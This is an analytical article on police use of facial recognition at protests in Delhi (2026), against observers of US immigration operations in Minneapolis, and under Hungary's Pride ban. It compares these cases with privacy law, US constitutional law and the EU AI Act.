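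The Wire's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* describes the case of Ali (not his real name), whose arrest that March relied centrally on facial recognition. He spent more than four and a half years in jail awaiting trial before he got bail, and he says police beat him until he bled. His case illustrates how long someone can wait for a trial at which to challenge a facial recognition match, though a single case cannot establish how often the matches were wrong.

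After another riot, in the Jahangirpuri district in 2022, the police planned to use matches as evidence in court. Sinha reports that they took more than 25 of the 37 people charged to a forensic laboratory for comparison with security video, and photographed suspects in a matching pose to make the result more accurate. Comparing one suspect with a video is less likely to turn up a chance resemblance than searching a large database. But even a correct match only places the suspect at the scene and doesn't show that he rioted.

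The Indian Express (2022) reported that Delhi police treated a facial recognition match as positive at 80%, according to records obtained by the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group. National Herald's *Delhi police's 80% match of facial recognition to catch accused* points out that this figure is a similarity score. It does not measure the share of matches that are correct, which nobody can know without testing the software.

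Police used the facial recognition system in 2021 after a rally at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi, where people had allegedly shouted anti-Muslim slogans. Officers told The Hindu that it could at best marginally narrow down suspects and was far from real-time surveillance. It has since helped in some ordinary investigations. The Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project* reports, citing police data, that it helped solve 39 cases in five police station areas. The database covered about 350,000 people.

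### The student protest of 2026

On 20 June 2026 students began a sit-in at Jantar Mantar after someone leaked the paper for NEET-UG, the national entrance exam for medical schools. An online collective called the Cockroach Janta Party led the protest. On 20 July police stopped a march to parliament, and clashes followed. The education minister resigned on 25 July and the organisers called off the protest.

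The police have confirmed that they used live facial recognition. The Week (2026) reported that they had placed four units at key entry and exit points after the clashes. Police sources quoted in *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* (Mehrotra, 2026) said that the cameras compared faces with police records in real time, but not with Aadhaar, the national identity database. The police were looking for people including "history-sheeters" and "bad characters", police terms for people with a criminal past or reputation, who may not be wanted for anything. The police also called the system a "strong deterrent". Cameras that deter people with police records from starting fights may also deter them from protesting, which they still have a right to do.

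Rahim's petition alleges much more, including that police filmed people with drones, body-worn cameras and their own phones, often covertly, and put up no signs. It says police ran the video through facial recognition in a surveillance vehicle called Ikshana and wore AjnaLens smart glasses that could also recognise faces. Officers allegedly took fingerprints at random and searched a national database for them without arresting anyone. They also allegedly filmed women in rain-soaked clothes and threatened to send young protesters' photographs to their parents and colleges. The petition includes purchase records for the glasses, but these would show only that police bought them, not that officers wore them at the protest.

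Aditya Infotech supplied the vehicle under its CP Plus brand, and Dimension NXG makes the glasses. Rahim's lawyer alleged in the Supreme Court that these private companies host the data, according to The Pioneer's *SC agrees to hear plea on facial recognition at Jantar Mantar* (2026). A company can supply a device without having access to what it records, but The News Minute reports that, according to the petition, the police have disclosed no agreement governing such access.

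The petition also cites a reply in which the police confirmed that they had not carried out a privacy impact assessment for facial recognition. Such an assessment would normally set out whose faces the police intend to scan, how long they will keep the data and who can see it. Without one, the police's later assurances on these points are hard to check.

### What the police told the Supreme Court

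In an August affidavit, the police said they had identified 2,873 people with criminal records at the site between 20 and 26 July. They linked 92 of them to more than ten cases each. They described the technology as a legitimate and proportionate way to keep order and denied monitoring the crowd indiscriminately.

Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* that the police also said the system captures only the faces of people already booked for earlier offences. This can't be literally true, because the software must analyse a face before it can tell whether the person is in the database. The police may have meant that the system keeps only the matches, which would be a real protection for everyone else if anyone outside the force could verify it.

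The affidavit also said that the database covers people accused of serious offences, not petty ones such as traffic violations. Yet 1,884 of the 2,873 people flagged, almost two thirds, were in a residual category of other offences. Unnamed officials had linked the remaining 989 to heinous crimes, a claim Hindustan Times could not verify (*Police identify 2,873 protesters with ‘criminal backgrounds’*, 2026). The affidavit did not specify whether those flagged were convicts, defendants or just people named in a case.

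The total is surprisingly high. Rahim puts the protest's peak at just over 10,000 people. Even if 10,000 different people had come on each of the seven days, the police would have identified about one in 24. At King's Cross in May, London's cameras produced one alert for about every 4,400 faces. Delhi's database is about 20 times as long as London's watchlist, which might raise the rate to one match in 220 faces. The protest may have attracted many people with police records, as the government claimed. If it didn't, many of the matches were probably wrong.

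### Matches with people in prison

There is some direct evidence of wrong matches. An investigation looked up 205 of the flagged people in police, prison and court records. Sankpal's *Delhi Police Facial Recognition Flaw* attributes the investigation to The Indian Express, and Civilsdaily gives its results.

| Accused of | People checked | In prison when flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 101 | 17 |
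| Rape or sexual offences against children | 67 | 4 |
| Attempted murder | 37 | 4 |
| Total | 205 | 25 |

Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) reported this as at least 25 of 2,873 people, or less than 1%. The investigation covered only 205 of those people, so the share it found was 12%.

Even 12% is a minimum for this group, because the check could not reveal a wrong match with someone who was free. A rough estimate of all the wrong matches is

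wrong matches ≈ flagged prisoners ÷ share of the database in prison

If half of the people in the database who were accused of these crimes were in prison, 25 flagged prisoners would imply about 50 wrong matches, or 24% of the 205. If a quarter were in prison, there would be about 100 wrong matches, or 49%. Both estimates depend on the software being as likely to confuse a protester with a prisoner as with someone who is free. The results may not apply to people with less serious records, who are less likely to be in prison. Some of the errors could come from the records rather than the software, for example if an officer filed a photograph under the wrong name.

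### A criminal case based on the list

On 1 September the Supreme Court closed the criminal cases over the protests of 20 to 25 July throughout India and barred new ones. The government had promised this to the protest's leaders. But the police asked for an exception, and the Court allowed them to register a new case against the 2,873 people on their list.

The solicitor general, Tushar Mehta, said that the investigation would cover only injuries and property damage, not attendance at the protest. According to Supreme Court Observer's *SC quashes Jantar Mantar protest FIRs across India*, the chief justice said of the 2,873 people, "We don't say they are offenders." Vrinda Grover, one of the lawyers at the hearing, objected that the police had linked these people to the site but not to any offence there.

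Grover's objection is strong. Under the order, a student without a record who threw a stone on 20 July no longer faces prosecution, but a man with an old case against him who stood and listened may face an investigation. It would be more sensible to start with video of the violence and work out who was in it, though the police could reply that people with violent records are a sensible place to start looking for those responsible.

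If the police installed the four units after the clashes of 20 July, a match at an entrance on 25 July does not place anyone at those clashes. The system flagged all 25 prisoners between 24 and 26 July. The police may have identified other people from earlier footage. LiveLaw (2026) reported that Mehta had told the Court in August that the police used social media "and other things too". The list would be better evidence if it gave the source and time of each identification.

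The main safeguard is the police's promise not to act on a match until officers have confirmed in the field that the person was there. Those checks were still pending when the prison records came to light in early September. By 9 October the police had registered the new case against about 2,800 people, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi Police files new FIR against 2,800 people with criminal antecedents* (2026). That figure is too rounded to show whether they had removed the 25 prisoners. The police do not notify people whom the system flags, so someone who was elsewhere may not know that they need to prove it. However, the Court ordered the police to file the list of names.

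### Rahim's petition and the right to privacy

Rahim filed the petition in late July, relying mainly on *Puttaswamy v. Union of India*. In that 2017 case the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right under Article 21 of the constitution, which protects life and personal liberty. Any interference with privacy must pass a test much like the three-part test in human rights law.

Rahim's best argument is that the scanning had no legal basis. He says that no statute lets Delhi Police collect biometric data from people at a lawful assembly, and that the force's own standing orders are not law. The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act 2022 allows police to take measurements from certain people, such as those they have arrested, but not from a crowd. On his account, Delhi lacks even the kind of law that the European Court found too vague in *Glukhin*, a case against Russia.

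He also argues that the scanning was disproportionate because it covered everyone present, though they were not suspected of anything. He asks the Court to prohibit facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law authorising it. He also asks that people be able to see their data and have it deleted.

The police replied that they lawfully hold the biometrics of people with criminal records. This may justify keeping the database, but it does not explain what law allows them to scan thousands of people who are not in it. Their argument about public order is stronger, since there had been violence on 20 July, but it supports looking for people suspected of that violence more than for anyone with a record.

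The case also raises the question of how much privacy people can expect in public. Basu and Sonkar note that in *Puttaswamy* the Court held that people do not give up their privacy merely by being in a public place. Justice Chelameswar added that privacy in public depends on the context. People who whisper in public are claiming some privacy, but someone using a loudspeaker is not.

A protester using a loudspeaker wants people to hear a message but may not want the police to know who is delivering it. The software also does more than an officer who happens to recognise a wanted man in a crowd, though the police could argue that the two are the same. No officer knows 350,000 faces, and an officer can recognise a wanted man without measuring the face of everyone around him. Singh argues in *When State Watches Protest* that the Court could at least rule that a practice without a basis in statute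 may not continue just because nobody has stopped it.

The Court agreed to hear Rahim's petition on 13 August, together with earlier ones on the same issue. On 3 November it issued notice, a formal request for a response, on a plea against facial surveillance at designated protest sites. Jain (2026), in *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?*, reports that Justice Joymalya Bagchi raised the question in the article's title. This plea was probably separate from Rahim's, because the legal news site LiveLaw indexes Jain's article under protests against Gyanesh Kumar, the chief election commissioner, and its August article, *Supreme Court Agrees To Hear MP's Plea* (Shrivastava, 2026), under Rahim's name. Neither the notice nor the September order decided whether the scanning was lawful, and the Court said the order would not be a binding precedent.

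## How US federal agencies identified protesters in 2025 and 2026

American immigration agents carry facial recognition on their phones, whereas Delhi Police scanned protesters with cameras at a fixed site. In the winter of 2025–26, the agents used it on people who came to watch them or protest against them. Many of these agents work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

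The best-documented cases come from Minneapolis and neighbouring St Paul. In early December 2025 DHS began Operation Metro Surge, which sent thousands of agents there to arrest undocumented immigrants. Small groups of residents gathered wherever the agents went, blowing whistles and filming on their phones.

### What Mobile Fortify does

ICE began using its Mobile Fortify app on 20 May 2025. According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, agents can use it to photograph a person's face, fingerprints or identity document. The phone sends the pictures to Customs and Border Protection, whose systems compare them with government records and return possible matches. The matching software comes from NEC, which has also supplied London's Metropolitan Police.

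404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, which draws on the app's user manuals, reports that the app shows an agent a person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has decided that the person should be deported. A leaked email quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* told deportation officers to use the app on people whose identity they did not know, which would include almost everyone at a protest.

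The manuals give the number of images searched as 200 million. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion-Image Database* (2026) puts the databases behind the app at more than 1.2 billion face images, though a single search may not cover all of them. As with London's handheld searches, a larger database means more chance resemblances. Suppose the software wrongly matches a face with a stranger's picture once in a billion comparisons. For someone who is not in the database, the chance of at least one wrong match among N pictures is

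1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)ᴺ

If a facial recognition system had a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match in each comparison, and errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match per search would be about 18% for a database of 200 million pictures and 70% for one of 1.2 billion. The real error rate may be different, but a rate that sounds negligible can still produce many wrong names.

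Court testimony has revealed at least one wrong identification. In an Oregon case, an agent testified about using the app on a woman in custody. It returned two different names for her, both wrong. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, and most people whom the app misidentifies have no way of finding out.

DHS's inventory describes the app's results as "possible matches". But Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, says ICE officials have told lawmakers that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of someone's status. He also says an officer may disregard a birth certificate showing American citizenship if the app indicates otherwise. If agents work that way, they are no longer using the app just to inform their own decisions.

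ICE says it did not itself test the matching software, because CBP runs it. In the 2025 inventory, months after agents had started using the app, ICE still listed its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, independent review and appeals process as "in progress".

### A photograph kept for 15 years

People cannot refuse a scan by ICE's facial recognition app, according to an internal DHS document described in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. DHS keeps the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years. Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* adds that the app can attach the location to each record. It also reports that DHS may keep the record even if the search finds no match, whereas Britain's live facial recognition systems delete non-matches immediately.

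The same document stated that the app needed a privacy impact assessment. According to EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT Nov2025* (2025), from a coalition of campaign groups, privacy officers at ICE and CBP decided that existing paperwork for other systems was enough. That paperwork covered databases, but the new risk came from agents being able to search them on the street.

### Scans of observers in Minneapolis

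Photographs and videos show agents scanning faces with their phones at protests in Minneapolis, according to Biometric Update's *ICE, FBI expand facial recognition use to protest investigations*. Agents told at least seven American citizens that they were being recorded with facial recognition, by local activists' count.

The most detailed account comes from Nicole Cleland, a 56-year-old volunteer with a group that observes ICE. On 10 January 2026 she was driving behind an agent who stopped, walked over and addressed her by name, though they had never met. He told her he had facial recognition and that his body camera was recording. Three days later she received an email cancelling her membership of two government schemes that speed up airport checks, with no reason given.

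Cleland's account is good evidence that an agent used her name to unsettle her, but weaker evidence that he identified her by facial recognition, because he could have looked up her number plate. The timing of the email is suspicious, and the government could clear this up by explaining why it cancelled her membership.

Agents in Minneapolis also had Clearview AI, a commercial service that held more than 50 billion images from the internet in June 2024. DHS had acknowledged using it to investigate child exploitation, and a $3.75 million contract in September 2025 extended its use to attacks on law enforcement. An agent investigating a scuffle at a protest could therefore search personal photos that people had posted online.

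### Is there a list of protesters?

In one video, an agent photographs a peaceful protester and tells her she is now in a "domestic terrorism" database. A DHS spokeswoman denied that the department had such a database but said it monitored and investigated threats, assaults and obstruction. Tom Homan, the White House official in charge of border policy, had said in a television interview that he wanted a database of people arrested for interfering with or assaulting agents.

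These statements don't necessarily conflict, because the agent may have been bluffing and Homan was talking about people whom officers had arrested. But even if the denial is true, the department would keep a record of the woman's face and location for up to 15 years if the agent used Mobile Fortify. Someone could later search for every scan near a particular protest and produce a list of those present, whatever the department called that list.

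### The FBI's search of posted video

The FBI used retrospective facial recognition in at least one Minneapolis case. Agents took stills from protest videos that the public had posted online and ran them through a facial recognition system. The search produced a name, which later appeared in a federal criminal complaint about alleged property damage. The FBI's own system can search hundreds of millions of images, including mugshots and photos from driving licences and visa applications. Police in the Baltimore area reportedly matched protesters' social media pictures in a similar way in 2015, with help from Geofeedia.

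This use is easier to defend than scanning observers, because the agents were investigating a particular offence and had a picture of a suspect. But as in Delhi, a match alone would not show that the person had done the damage.

Agents do not need a warrant to use a video that anyone can watch, and neither the person who posted it nor anyone else in it receives notice of the search. Observers who post recordings to hold federal agents to account therefore also supply the FBI with pictures of people nearby.

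### What *Tincher v. Noem* decided about force

On 17 December 2025 six people who had observed or protested against the operation sued DHS with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). They complained of arrests, chemical sprays, stops at gunpoint and intimidation. The first plaintiff, Susan Tincher, had gone to see what agents were doing in her neighbourhood. She says she stood about six feet away and asked, "Are you ICE?", and that agents pulled her to the ground within about 15 seconds. They shackled her and held her for more than five hours. ICE says she refused to step back and tried to push an officer out of the way.

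Judge Katherine Menendez granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, on 16 January 2026. The order, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Tincher v. Noem* (2026), barred agents on the operation from four things:

- retaliating against peaceful protesters and observers who were not obstructing them
- arresting such people in retaliation, without reasonable suspicion or probable cause
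- using pepper spray or similar weapons on them in retaliation
- stopping cars without reasonable suspicion that the occupants were forcibly interfering or otherwise breaking the law against assaulting or obstructing federal officers

None of the four mentions photographing faces, searching databases or keeping records. Menendez wrote that she could not forbid conduct that the plaintiffs themselves had not experienced, so she left out even a specific protection for filming agents, though she thought the Constitution probably protected such filming.

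The injunction's ban on retaliation might have covered some uses of identification. If an agent had looked up an observer's name to punish her by cancelling her travel privileges, her lawyers could have argued that this violated the ban. They had little time to try, because the federal appeals court for the region suspended the injunction on 21 January.

Five days later, in *Tincher v. Noem* (2026), the Eighth Circuit kept the injunction suspended until it could decide the appeal. The judges considered the protected group too broad, since the plaintiffs' encounters involved different officers, places and behaviour. They also found the terms too vague, because they thought an order not to retaliate against peaceful protesters merely told agents to obey the law. They had watched the videos and described a fast-changing mixture of peaceful and obstructive conduct, with some people blocking vehicles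 and then rejoining the crowd. One of the three judges, Raymond Gruender, would have kept the ban on pepper spray in force because trained agents could understand it.

The majority's point about vagueness is less convincing for pepper spray than for retaliation in general. An agent knows when he is spraying someone, and already has to judge whether that person is in his way. A clear rule about identification might also have survived this objection, because "do not scan the face of anyone you do not suspect of an offence" is much more precise than "do not retaliate".

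The ACLU of Minnesota called the decision "incredibly disappointing". Its lawyers had made an emergency request to restore the injunction after federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a Minneapolis man, on 24 January.

### How the case ended

Homan announced the end of the operation on 12 February. The plaintiffs then asked the court to dissolve their injunction. The government had opposed the injunction but now wanted it kept in place so that the appeal could continue. It suspected that the plaintiffs were trying to avoid a ruling by the appeals court and would soon ask for a new injunction. It also noted that 500 agents were still in the area and that protests were continuing. The case, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, was renamed *Tincher v. Mullin* (2026) after a new homeland security secretary took office. Menendez dissolved the injunction on 8 April because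 the operation it covered was over.

The plaintiffs had meanwhile widened their case. The ACLU's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) added a journalists' union and a news organisation, relied on more than 100 sworn declarations and accused agents of following observers home to intimidate them. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it was moot and that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek orders about future conduct. On 21 September, O'Neal's *ACLU ICE lawsuit over use of force during Operation Metro Surge dismissed* (2026) reported that a federal judge had dismissed the case.

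Agents in Minnesota are therefore no longer under any injunction from the case. The injunction had never set a clear rule on identifying protesters. None of its four bans mentioned facial recognition, and the appeals court did not discuss the technology when it suspended them.

### Drones over Los Angeles

Federal agents faced large protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, after raids there. CBP confirmed that it had flown Predator drones over the area. It said the drones supported immigration officers and watched over their safety, and that it was not monitoring activity protected by the First Amendment. A drone that films a street to protect officers also films the protesters there, so whether it is monitoring them depends mainly on what the agency does with the video. Faces are probably too small to match from the height at which these drones fly, but an operator could follow a person from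 the crowd to a car or a front door, which can identify them just as well.

People in the crowd also filmed the agents, though they could not identify masked agents nearly as easily as the agents could identify them. Some agents objected to being filmed. According to the ACLU's complaint, an agent in Pasadena pulled a gun on a man who was photographing the agent's number plate. Two days later, agents tackled Job Garcia, who was recording an arrest outside a shop in Hollywood, and held him for more than 24 hours. That September, a federal judge in Los Angeles granted an injunction to journalists, observers and protesters, finding that officers had used crowd-control weapons "with surprising savagery". Like the Minnesota case, this one was mainly about force.

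### Searching number plates

Police can also use the cars parked near a protest to find out who attended. Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that photograph passing cars, along with software that reads their license plates. Police departments can search the records from each other's cameras, and officers enter a reason for each search.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of more than 12 million Flock searches made between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that more than 50 federal, state and local agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Some concerned the "No Kings" marches against President Trump in June and October 2025.

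The hundreds of searches linked to protests are a tiny share of the 12 million, and some officers may have been looking for a driver who had attacked marchers. The count is probably too low, however, because an officer who types only "investigation" leaves no sign that the search was about a protest. A number plate also identifies a car's owner rather than its driver, so someone who lends a car to a friend could be linked to a march they knew nothing about.

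Federal agencies want more number-plate data. FedScoop reports that a DHS tool for capturing number plates became operational in September 2025, and 404 Media reports that the FBI wants to buy access to plate readers nationwide. Probably only a couple of companies, including Flock, could supply that access.

### Can identifying someone violate the Constitution?

Suppose a woman watches an arrest from the pavement. An agent photographs her from three metres away, the app returns her name, and he walks off without speaking to her. American courts would have to decide whether he violated her rights under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, or the First, which protects speech and assembly.

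A federal agent who photographs a protester and looks up the photograph has not seized her under the Fourth Amendment if she is free to leave. It is harder to say whether he has searched her. The Supreme Court said in 1973 that nobody can reasonably expect their face to be a mystery to the world, and police have long been free to photograph people in public. On that view, the Constitution does not restrict looking up the photograph.

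Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, argues that the scan differs from the photograph because it extracts a unique identifier from the face, much as fingerprinting does from a finger. He points to a ruling that police may not take fingerprints during a brief street stop, even if they have reasonable suspicion of a crime. The comparison is sound with respect to privacy, but courts may not accept it. When the Michigan Supreme Court restricted such fingerprinting in 2022, it relied on the officer having to touch the person's body. Mobile Fortify does not require physical contact, even to take fingerprints.

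The argument that identifying someone is a search is stronger when agents do it repeatedly or follow the person's movements. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of location records from someone's phone company, even if every place the person visited was public. In 2021 a federal appeals court applied that reasoning to planes that had photographed most of Baltimore every day, because police could use the pictures to reconstruct where people went. Weeks of number-plate records raise a similar problem, but a single face scan probably does not.

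The First Amendment gives protesters limited protection against surveillance. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because exposure would have put people off joining. But in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Court ruled that people who objected to the Army's monitoring of political meetings could not sue merely because the programme's existence discouraged them. They had to show that it had harmed them or specifically threatened to.

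A protester whom an agent only scans therefore has a weak case. Her case is much stronger if the agent scanned her because she was protesting and then used her name to punish her. That would be retaliation, which the First Amendment forbids even when the agent uses an otherwise lawful power. Cleland's lost travel privileges are the kind of concrete harm that such a claim needs, if she can prove the connection. But the government holds most of the evidence, as it did in *Glukhin*. American law gives protesters less help than the European Court gave in that case, where it was willing to infer what the Russian police had concealed and treated the identification itself as an interference with private life.

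### Threats to agents and "investigative leads"

The government defends identifying protesters mainly by saying that its agents are in danger. ICE said that in one incident in December 2025, 60 to 70 protesters surrounded officers, threw rocks and snowballs, and injured some of the officers. Video shows people throwing snow and trying to pull a woman away from an agent. An officer who has been hit has a legitimate reason to find out who did it, and the thrower may be gone by the time help arrives. DHS calls Mobile Fortify a lawful tool, and federal policy usually describes a facial recognition match as an investigative lead that agents must confirm before acting on it.

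This is a reason to identify the person who threw a rock, but not to scan the people filming from across the street. Menendez made a similar point about force when she wrote that the government had not explained why stopping violence required arresting peaceful observers. Accusations of assault can also be wrong, so an agent's word is not always a sound basis for a search. Although a dismissal does not prove that nothing happened, federal judges had dismissed at least 19 cases against Minnesotans accused of assaulting federal officers by the end of July 2026, and many of the cases were linked to a single agent, according to KFGO's *19 cases against Minnesotans accused of assaulting federal officers dismissed so far* (2026).

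Describing matches as leads also does not address the concerns of an observer who has committed no offence. It protects people from being convicted on a match alone, but she was never at risk of that. Her concern is that, even before anyone confirms the match, agents know her name, may know where she lives and will keep her picture until about 2041.

### What limits exist

Minneapolis has barred its own police from using facial recognition since 2021. Federal agents still used it on the city's streets, because a city cannot control how federal officers do their jobs. City rules may matter more when local police take part in federal work. Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026) cites reports that CBP released a face-scanning app for local officers doing immigration enforcement, and that the app later disappeared from Google's app store.

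States have more control over the data they collect themselves. Illinois forbids its police to share number-plate records for immigration enforcement. In 2025 state officials found that Flock had nevertheless given CBP access to Illinois cameras, and the company paused its trials with federal agencies. The Illinois rule depends on why an agency wants the data, so it might not prevent a search about a protest.

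Democratic senators asked ICE in November 2025 to stop using facial recognition in American cities. Agents were using it in Minneapolis within weeks. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law specifically regulating how federal agents use the technology at protests.

The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights. A photograph of someone at a demonstration, stored with the place where an agent took it, looks very much like such a record. But the Act exempts records relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity, and DHS could argue that protecting its agents is one. A court would then have to decide whether the exemption covers a record of someone who was only watching.

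## Hungary's Pride ban and the EU AI Act

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a law on how police may use facial recognition in public. Its AI Act has banned most live use since 2 February 2025. Six weeks later, Hungary, an EU member, passed a law that let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway.

### How the ban worked

In 2021 Viktor Orbán's government made it illegal to show under-18s content that promotes or displays homosexuality or gender reassignment. The Hungarian National Assembly's *Act III of 2025* (2025) extended this rule to public assemblies, forbidding any that break it or present the "core element" of the prohibited content. Parliament passed the act on 18 March 2025, within 24 hours and without public consultation. Hungary was the first EU country to outlaw assemblies on LGBT themes, according to ILGA-Europe's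 *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026).

The president's office, Sándor Palace, defended the law as protecting children from "unsolicited interfering behaviour and influences". A march is harder for a child to avoid than a book, but the ban applied whether or not the marchers did anything unsuitable for children. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026), a proposal for repeal by several civil society groups, reports that Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, interpreted the law as making an assembly illegal if homosexuality or transgender identity appeared at it in any way. The Kúria approved a ban on a Pride march in Pécs that also commemorated victims of the Holocaust.

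Taking part in a banned assembly became an infraction, or petty offence, with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Offenders could not do community service instead, and the tax authority could collect the money after 30 days even if they had appealed. The state had to spend the fines on child protection.

### From a face in the crowd to five names

Before 2025, Hungarian police could use facial recognition only for infractions that could be punished with jail, as ECNL, a European group that works on civil society law, explains in *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*. Attending a banned Pride march carried only a fine, so the government needed a wider rule. Act III removed this restriction for all infractions, including jaywalking.

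*New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (Simon, Iwańska and colleagues, 2025) describes how a facial recognition search works, based largely on Hungarian legislation. Its authors work for four civil liberties groups. Police film the assembly and take a still picture of someone's face from the video. They send it to a system run by the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences, which is independent of the police. The system converts the face into a template and compares it with templates made from pictures on identity cards, passports and driving licences, and from criminal and asylum records. It returns codes for the five closest matches, and police decide which, if any, is the person in the video.

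This register is much broader than the lists police used in London and Delhi, which contained people the police were looking for or already had a record of. A Hungarian search can identify almost any adult who has an identity document.

Returning five matches also makes the officer's judgment more important. The five probably include the right person, because most Hungarians have a picture in the register, but they also include at least four other people whose faces the software rated as similar. If police searched for 1,000 marchers and each match belonged to a different person, they would receive 5,000 candidates, at least 4,000 of them wrong.

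Even a correct facial recognition match does not prove the new offence. Under Act III, participants commit it only if they stay after police at the scene have explicitly told them the assembly is illegal. Video of someone's face does not show that they heard the announcement. Police might find it easier to use an older infraction, attending an assembly they have banned.

### Budapest Pride in June 2025

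The mayor of Budapest, Gergely Karácsony, tried to avoid the ban by making Pride an official city event, but police banned it anyway. Hundreds of thousands marched on 28 June without major incidents, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Hungary*. *„Számítunk pár fős ellentüntetésre”* (Vatai, 2026) cites estimates of more than 300,000, compared with 35,000 in 2024. The organisers' spokeswoman thought that many had come mainly to oppose the government.

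The authorities then announced that they would not fine the participants. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that people saw facial recognition vans at Pride in Budapest and at the Pécs march that autumn. These sightings do not show that police searched for anyone's face, and there is no known case of police identifying a marcher with facial recognition.

The organisers fared worse. Prosecutors charged Karácsony in January 2026 for holding the march and charged the organiser of Pécs Pride two weeks later. Police did not need software to identify either of them, since both had organised their marches openly.

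### After the election

Orbán lost the election of April 2026, and Péter Magyar became prime minister in May. Police found no reason to ban that year's Pride, although the assembly law had not changed. The march took place on 27 June (ABC News, *Tens of thousands march in the first Budapest Pride*, 2026). The police decision showed how much the right to march depended on who was in government.

On 21 April, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 restriction on content breached EU law, including the values on which the EU is founded. The case dated from 2022, before the AI Act existed, and concerned the child protection law rather than facial recognition. The ruling still undermined the assembly ban, which relied on that restriction.

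On 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to replace the restriction (Bayer, *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*, 2026). The new version protects children from content that could "seriously impair" their development and no longer mentions sexual orientation or gender identity (Meduza, *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions*, 2026). Police have therefore lost the grounds on which they banned Pride.

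In June the Hungarian Helsinki Committee and its partners asked parliament to restore the limits on facial recognition that applied before Act III, then consult the public on which offences are serious enough to justify the technology. Neither Meduza's report of the October vote nor *Elfogadták az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt* (Benics, 2026) mentions any change to police powers to use it. Unless parliament has narrowed those powers separately, police can still search for the face of someone suspected of any infraction, at a protest about any subject.

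### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act's ban covers "remote biometric identification", which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing them with a database. Under Article 5, police may not do this in real time in places open to the public, except for three purposes:

- finding particular missing people or victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
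- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying someone suspected of a serious crime

For the last of these, the crime must be one of 16 types listed in the Act, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, and must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Rioting, criminal damage and attending a banned march are not on the list.

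Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and get permission from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency they can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop and delete the data. Police in any country can use the exceptions only if national law provides for them and sets detailed rules.

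These conditions are stricter than British practice. London's operation at King's Cross would probably not have met them, if they had applied there, because its watchlist included anyone wanted by the courts.

### The weaker rules for later searches

The Act classes later identification as a "high-risk" use, which it regulates but does not ban. Police who want to search for a suspect in recorded video generally need permission from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review.

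| | Real-time identification | Later identification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned, with exceptions | Allowed, with conditions |
| Suspects police may look for | Those suspected of a listed serious crime | Those suspected or convicted of any criminal offence |
| Permission | Beforehand, or requested within 24 hours if urgent | Beforehand or within 48 hours |
| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2026 under the original timetable |

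The permission rule for later searches has a large exception. Police do not need permission to identify a potential suspect for the first time if they rely on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If a video shows a stranger throwing a bottle, they can search for the person's face without asking a judge. Police often want to do this after a protest. The Act does forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person. For both kinds of identification, it also forbids decisions that harm someone legally if they are based only on the software's output.

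In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as Hungary's. The delay makes no difference to the Pride marches of 2025 or June 2026, which took place before the rules' original start date. It also makes little difference to high-risk systems already in use, because public authorities have until August 2030 to make them comply, unless their design changes significantly. Hungary's system could therefore escape these rules for years.

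Other EU law already applies to later searches. The Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police, allows biometric data to be processed only when strictly necessary. Identifying a peaceful marcher to collect a €500 fine would be hard to justify under that standard. Hungary is also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in *Glukhin* that using facial recognition to identify a peaceful protester over a minor offence breached the Convention.

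### Is a search minutes after filming "real-time"?

Suppose police film a woman crossing a bridge with the march at three o'clock. An officer could run an image of her face through facial recognition software and get five possible matches by 3:05, while she is still on the bridge, or wait until Tuesday and run the same image through the same software.

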